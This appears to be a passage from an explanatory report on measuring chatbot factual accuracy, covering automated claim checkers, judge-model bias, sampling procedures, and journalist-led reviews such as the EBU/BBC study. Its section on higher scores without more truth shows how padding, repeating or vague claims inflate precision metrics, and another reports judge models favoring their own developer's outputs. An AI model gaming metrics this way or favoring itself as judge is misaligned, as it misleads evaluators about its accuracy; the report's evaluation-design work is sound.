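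DeepFact-Eval agreed with 84.6% of the labels in SciFact and 82.0% of those in Factcheck-Bench, two older sets of labelled claims. When the researchers re-examined the disagreements, they found that many of the labels were wrong or ambiguous, and they raised the checker's estimated accuracy to 94.7% and 93.0%. A review limited to disagreements can only raise a checker's score, because it misses claims that the checker and the label both get wrong. Finding those claims requires re-examining a sample of the agreements too.

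### Why reader ratings can't replace checking

Asking readers how credible an answer seems would be much cheaper, but testers can't work out an error rate from an overall rating if good style can make up for false statements. According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt system that gave correct information. The two systems differed in both style and accuracy, so the result doesn't mean that readers never notice errors, and they might well prefer the accurate one of two equally fluent chatbots.

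*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a related experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. People trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was what the researchers called "ridiculously wrong". A developer could therefore improve a chatbot's ratings by making it chattier. The same effect could distort tests built from conversations in which users flagged an error, since people may flag fewer errors in friendly, fluent prose.

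### Higher scores without more truth

Even with a perfect checker, a model can also score better without knowing anything new. The table shows how some simple changes to the invented IgG paragraph affect its scores. Recall is measured against the ten-fact list for the same question.

| Change to the paragraph | Supported claims | Precision | F1@K, with K at 64 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 8 | 75% | 0.17 | 60% |
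| Add four trivial truths, such as "IgG is an antibody" | 10 of 12 | 83% | 0.26 | 60% |
| Repeat the six true claims in other words | 12 of 14 | 86% | 0.31 | 60% |
| Replace "about five years" with "for some time" | 7 of 8 | 88% | 0.19 | 60% |
| Keep only the first sentence | 1 of 1 | 100% | 0.03 | 10% |

F1@K penalises the short answer, as its developers intended, but it rewards padding even more than precision does. None of the changes raises recall. The vague version is better than the false one, but it doesn't match the fact that protection lasts only for the first few months, and a parent learns nothing from it.

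Zhengping Jiang and colleagues showed in *Core* (2024) that obvious or repeated claims can inflate FActScore and similar scores. Their filter, also called Core, runs after an answer is split into claims and before those claims are checked. It selects unique, informative claims, and they reported that it made existing scores much harder to inflate. An ideal filter would bring the paragraph back to eight claims and 75% after the second and third changes in the table. It wouldn't help with the one-sentence answer, and it would catch the vague claim only if it treated "for some time" as uninformative.

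*CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) describes a program that splits sentences into claims and includes a similar check for repetition. The program turns each claim into a vector, treats two claims as duplicates if their cosine similarity is at least 0.92, and deletes the one that covers less of the original sentence. It doesn't check for triviality, so it would keep "IgG is an antibody". The experiments test how well the program splits sentences, but not whether padding an answer would still raise its score.

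Filtering out duplicate claims by comparing their vectors has the same weakness as BERTScore, because claims that differ only in a number have similar vectors. If an answer first gives the length of protection as six months and later as five years, the filter might delete the false claim as a duplicate. A safer filter would treat two claims as duplicates only if each implies the other.

To find out how easily padding inflates a score, a tester can add trivial and repeated true statements to a few dozen answers and score them again. If the scores rise, part of any difference between two models may come from how much they pad.

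### Changing the judge or the search engine

A judge model may favor text from its own family. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in 2024 that models such as GPT-4 tended to score their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. Comparing a claim with a web page depends less on taste than grading a summary does. But models from one developer may have learned the same false claims, and a judge is likely to accept a false claim that it has also learned.

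OpenAI used o3 to judge the answers in its tests of GPT-5, and o3 was also one of the models tested. Its own answers got the highest error rates, so a bias in their favor can't explain why o3 came last. But such a bias could have made the gap between o3 and the other models look smaller than it was.

A tester can look for favoritism by having two judges check two models. Suppose judge A, from the same developer as model A, flags 4% of model A's claims and 7% of model B's. Judge B, from model B's developer, flags 6% of model A's claims and 5% of model B's. Each judge flags a smaller share of claims from its own developer's model. A difference in strictness alone wouldn't explain this, because the stricter judge would flag more claims from both models and both judges would still rank the models the same way. The tester needs hand-labelled claims to determine which judge is more accurate.

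Even without favoritism, the choice of judge matters. Huang and colleagues ran DeepFact-Eval with four different models on the same 621 sentences, about 39% of which were unsupported:

| Judge model | Accuracy | Share of sentences flagged | Would report if 5% were unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.2% | 36% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 37% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.5% | 38% | 18% |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.5% | 40% | 26% |

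The shares of flagged sentences are all close to the correct 39%. Qwen's is among the closest, even though more than a quarter of its verdicts were wrong, because the sentences it wrongly flagged nearly offset the ones it missed. These errors wouldn't cancel out in more accurate reports, where switching from Qwen to GPT-5 would cut the share of flagged sentences by more than half with no change in the reports themselves.

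Search engines rank pages differently and keep updating their results, so a repeated measurement may also use different evidence. If the tester saves every page the checker reads, a second judge can work from the same pages, and any difference in the verdicts must come from the judge. Running a new search with the original judge then isolates the effect of the search. More searching doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. With a larger search budget, GPT-Researcher's cost rose from $0.18 to $0.28 per claim, while its accuracy fell slightly to 68.3%.

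### A procedure for testing a checker

The tester first runs the checker on all the answers and then has people label a sample of the claims. A simple random sample is inefficient. Among 500 claims with a 5% error rate, only about 25 are false, so an estimated catch rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 16 points. The margin on the false-alarm rate is only about two points, but it affects the corrected error rate more. In the opening example, lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 3% raises the corrected error rate from 5% to 7.5%, while raising it to 7% lowers the corrected rate to 2.4%.

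It is better to sample flagged and unflagged claims separately and use

$$p = r\,a + (1-r)\,b$$

where a is the share of flagged claims that people find to be false, and b the share of unflagged claims. In the example, a is 46% and b is 1.1%, which again gives 5%. With 200 flagged and 400 unflagged claims, the margin of error is about 1.1 points, compared with 1.7 points for 600 claims chosen at random and labelled without a checker. Both margins assume independent claims, so the sample should come from as many different answers as possible. Each model needs its own sample, because a checker may miss more of one model's errors than another's.

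Two people should label each claim without seeing the checker's verdict or each other's. The percentage on which they agree can be misleading when errors are rare. If each person marks 5% of claims as false at random, they will still agree on 90.5% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

where A_o is the observed agreement and A_e the agreement expected by chance. Agreement on 92% of the claims would then give a kappa of only 0.16, where 1 is perfect. People's agreement with a model is a different figure. The two people who reviewed GPT-5.1's matches for Wang and colleagues each agreed with more than 95% of them, but could have disagreed with each other on as many as 7.4%.

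Once both people have given their verdicts, they can read the checker's evidence and reconsider, as the experts in DeepFact did. They should do this for the disagreements and for a random sample of the claims everyone agreed on. The tester should keep the original verdicts, because once people have read the same evidence, their agreement no longer shows how reliable each of them is independently.

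Planted errors give a more precise catch rate, because the tester can make as many as needed. With 200 of them, an 80% catch rate has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. Huang and colleagues based theirs on mistakes that models had made in a pilot study. These included invented or wrongly credited sources, misread evidence (such as reversed cause and effect), and findings stretched too far. In the IgG paragraph, a tester could drop "at term" from the claim about the baby's IgG level, which would make it false for very premature babies. Someone then has to confirm that each change made the claim false.

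The tester should plant the errors in whole answers before splitting the answers into claims, so that the test also covers errors lost during splitting. Bouchard and colleagues found few such losses in their audit. Planted errors can be easier or harder to spot than a model's own, so the tester should compare their catch rate with the one from the hand-labelled sample. The tester should also add some planted errors to the batches that people label, with enough true claims that a labeller who rejects everything doesn't score well.

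Finally, the tester reruns the measurement with a judge from another developer, first on the saved pages and then with a new search. The tester then uses the hand-labelled claims to correct each result. If the judges still rank two models differently after the correction, the tester should publish both results without naming a winner.

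## Expert review of assistants in everyday use

Journalists and consumer groups usually test chatbots by giving the public versions questions that people really ask. A specialist then grades each reply as a whole, instead of splitting it into claims, and judges whether it is accurate, whether its sources support it, and whether it gives enough context. The result is the share of answers with a problem, which is closer to an answer-level error rate than to a claim-level one.

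### The broadcasters' study

The best-known test of this kind comes from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC. EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. They followed four steps:

1. **Questions.** The organisers chose 30 questions from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" They preferred subjects that most of the broadcasters had covered.
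2. **Answers.** In May and June 2025, staff put each question to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They began each one with a request to use their own broadcaster's sources where possible.
3. **Grading.** Journalists from the same broadcaster graded the answers without being told which assistant had written them. On each of five criteria, they could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader.
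4. **Review.** Project teams checked the significant problems that the journalists had reported.

271 journalists graded 2,709 answers to these questions. The last step could remove false alarms but wasn't designed to find problems journalists had missed, so it probably lowered the rates.

| Criterion | Answers with a significant problem | Range across broadcasters |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the five | 45% | 26–67% |
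| Sourcing | 31% | 14–51% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% | 8–40% |
| Context | 14% | 4–24% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | 1–17% |
| Opinion added and attributed to the broadcaster | 6% | 2–15% |

### What the 45% includes

The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), states in its headline that assistants "misrepresent news content" 45% of the time. That is misleading because the 45% also includes answers that contain only true statements but have no link to a source. Among answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's content, 15% misrepresented it through a significant inaccuracy.

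The report also lists the six questions where significant problems were most common and the six where they were least common, not counting problems with sourcing. The rates ranged from 9% for the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup to 48% for whether Trump was starting a trade war. The rates for the other 18 questions must fall between 18% and 38%, so between 23% and 35% of all answers had a significant problem other than sourcing.

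Gemini came last, also because of its sourcing. It had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants, and 72% of its answers had a sourcing problem. Without Gemini, the overall rate would fall from 45% to about 34%. But Gemini did best on general accuracy, excluding quotations. By the report's counts, 14% of its answers had significant inaccuracies, compared with 16% for Perplexity, 18% for Copilot and 20% for ChatGPT. Across all four assistants, the journalists rated half of the answers completely accurate and found only minor inaccuracies in another 31%.

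ChatGPT's 20% is close to the 20.6% of GPT-4o answers that OpenAI found to contain a major error. GPT-4o was the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. The questions and graders were different, so the match may be a coincidence, but it doesn't suggest that the journalists were unusually harsh about accuracy.

By the time the report came out in October 2025, GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model. By OpenAI's count, GPT-5 made major errors much less often, so the broadcasters' figure for ChatGPT was probably already too high. Yet the EBU was still citing the study's overall 45% figure in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Nobody seems to have repeated the study.

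### Worse answers or stricter graders

With about 120 answers graded per broadcaster, chance alone would typically move a rate of 45% by about nine points either way, much less than the observed range of 26% to 67%. Assistants may do worse in some languages, and some broadcasters may have graded more strictly than others. The EBU and BBC acknowledge both possibilities and warn against comparing countries. Having two broadcasters grade the same answers would help distinguish these explanations. For example, the BBC and the American broadcaster NPR could have swapped some of their English answers.

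The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. Among the answers it graded, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% in the first test to 37% in the second, and the share with a significant inaccuracy fell from 31% to 25%. The drop in inaccuracy is small enough to be chance, since the BBC graded 362 answers in the first test and 237 in the second. The first test used paid versions of several assistants, which may have made the improvement look smaller. The second probably had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which are hard for assistants, and this may have made the improvement look larger. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o both times and showed no improvement in accuracy.

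### Answers that mislead by leaving something out

A reader who knows the subject can notice what an answer leaves out. When asked whether to worry about bird flu, Copilot replied that outbreaks in mammals had doubled in a year and called this worrying. It didn't explain how the virus spreads or whether people could catch it. A claim-by-claim checker might find support for the doubling and give the answer a high score. The journalists could spot the omission without the prepared list of facts that a recall score requires, but each had to decide what a non-expert reader needed to know.

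Copilot had a significant context problem in 23% of its answers, compared with around 10% for the other assistants. The Swedish broadcaster SVT attributed this to Copilot giving the shortest answers. Measuring factual precision alone could miss this weakness.

Missing context can also change what a number means. Researchers recorded 219 extreme weather events in 2024 but had enough information to study only 29, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 events "analysed", or about one in nine. A strict checker would reject the claim because of the word "analysed", but a lenient one would accept it because 219 and 25 are in the source.

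The journalists also noticed problems with tone. Gemini denied that NASA astronauts had been stuck in space and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the space station instead of the planned eight days. A claim-by-claim check would count one false claim, but the reply also gave the user a reason to doubt something true.

Journalists reported that checking a single answer could take several hours, which makes it expensive to repeat the review often. The EBU and BBC say the method must change before it can serve as a regular benchmark.

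### The same 22 questions every day

For its first benchmark report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff graded the answers for factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance.

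TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the study, names the five chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Asking each of them 22 questions a day for 70 days would give about 7,700 answers.

The answers to many of the questions were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions. The errors that TRT Haber describes are mostly about time:

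| Subject | Answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| England's last major football trophy | 2022 on some days, 2025 on others | 2025, won by the women's team |
| Prime minister on September 15, 2026 (DeepSeek) | Keir Starmer | Andy Burnham, since July |
| Weekly payment to asylum seekers (Gemini and Claude, in some answers) | £8.86 | £9.95, since June 2025 |
| Small-boat arrivals, January to June 2026 (Gemini, on August 4) | 12,210 | A lower figure, without the arrivals on August 1 |

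Gemini calculated the last figure, 12,210, by subtracting July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to August 1, 14,526. The subtraction was correct, but the result still included the arrivals on August 1. The fact checkers could explain this mistake. An automatic checker could confirm both starting numbers but find no page that gives 12,210, so it might report a lack of evidence rather than an error.

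Asking the same question every day also reveals answers that change. If a chatbot gives the wrong year for the trophy on three days out of ten, a tester who asks once will mark the question either right or wrong, and either mark would misrepresent what users see over time. An automatic pipeline could repeat its questions too, but most tests of long answers so far have collected only one set of answers.

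Where rules differ between the four nations of the UK, several chatbots gave one nation's rules as if they applied throughout the UK. A checker that found an official page for that nation would probably accept the claim.

The test used only 22 questions, and repeating them for ten weeks doesn't make up for that. If a chatbot always got the same fifth of such questions wrong, the error rate from a random set of 22 would have a margin of error of about 17 points, however many days the test lasted. Full Fact also chose the questions itself, and several cover subjects where rules or figures had recently changed, so they probably produce more outdated answers than ordinary questions would.

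### False claims that are still spreading

In August 2026, Full Fact (2026) published a test in which it asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, on subjects that included AI-generated images, wars and royal disputes. It asked before and after publishing its own articles about this material, and several models gave misinformation both times.

Before a fact check appears, a chatbot with web search may find little except the false claim. Afterwards, a correction is available, so a false answer means that the chatbot didn't find it or didn't use it. Chatbots may also have done better on the benchmark's civic questions because fact checkers and officials have been correcting the older myths for years.

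Every question in the August test was about something fake or false, so the number of errors doesn't indicate how often ordinary users get false answers. The number is better evidence of how chatbots handle a rumour in its first days, which a test built from Wikipedia articles can't measure.

### Questions about money

The British consumer group Which? tested chatbots on consumer questions, including some on money. Gemini scored highest for overall accuracy, at 67%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity scored lowest, at 58%. The scores are for answer quality, so they don't mean that a third or more of the answers were false. The errors resemble those Full Fact found. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024, and ChatGPT referred people looking for a lost pension to an advice service that no longer exists.

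Testers for Which?'s *Can you trust AI?* asked ChatGPT how to invest "my £25k annual Isa allowance". An ISA is a tax-free savings account with an annual limit of £20,000. ChatGPT gave advice without correcting the figure, and someone who followed that advice could have broken the tax rules. A checker that looked only at the claims in ChatGPT's reply could miss this error, because the false figure was in the question.

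Which? also surveyed 4,189 UK adults in September 2025. About one in five of those who used AI said they always or often relied on it for medical advice, one in six for financial advice and just over one in ten for legal advice. Expert grading would suit those subjects too, but a doctor or lawyer would have to judge which omissions are dangerous.

### Election answers: 40% and 5%

Tests of this kind can produce very different results, as two did before the US elections of November 2026. According to Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026), the company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 40% of answers from eight models. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found a clear factual error in 5.1% of answers from seven chatbots.

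The word "clear" may explain part of the eightfold gap, and the two groups also asked different questions. The nonprofit found a higher rate of outdated or inaccurate answers, 13.9%, for questions about how to vote. Infobae notes that the news agency AFP, its source for Forum AI's result, didn't give the number of questions or the scoring method. Without those details, nobody can tell which figure is closer to what voters saw.

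The individual errors are easier to assess. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave November 3 as the deadline for requesting a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, when the real deadline was a week earlier. A voter who relied on this one wrong date would have applied too late.

An earlier Forum AI study, from May 2026, found errors in nearly 36% of answers about elections. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes its 12,542 responses as "expert-judged", but according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, the company graded them with its own AI model, built with advice from experts. The study should therefore be read as a judge-model result.

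Anthropic said in May that it would welcome a chance to review Forum AI's data and that it trains Claude to be politically even-handed. The makers of the other three chatbots didn't comment to The Straits Times. In the nonprofit's test, Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three questions about how to vote. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards might have been inactive, because part of the testing went through a programming interface instead of the public app. The nonprofit said it had compared the two and got similar results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

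### Graders with an interest in the result

The broadcasters compete with chatbots for readers and want payment for their content. DW took part in the study, and its statement about it, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, calls for regulation and for creators to get "a fair share in the returns". Forum AI's business is evaluating models, and Full Fact campaigns for independent scrutiny of AI companies. AI companies, by contrast, have an interest in low figures when they publish their own error rates.

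The broadcasters' interest in the result doesn't make it wrong. Their journalists knew their own reporting well enough to spot an altered quotation. Hiding the assistants' names made it harder to favor one over another, though the journalists could still have been strict with all four. The request to use a broadcaster's sources may also have caused some of the sourcing problems. For instance, ChatGPT cited the Wikipedia page about the Finnish broadcaster Yle in an answer about the Pope, which it probably wouldn't have done if the question hadn't mentioned Yle.

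Full Fact publishes its questions and model answers, so others can challenge its grading. The broadcasters could also have mixed in short answers written by journalists, without telling graders which ones they were. If graders had found significant problems in, say, 10% of those answers, readers would have had a baseline for the 45%.
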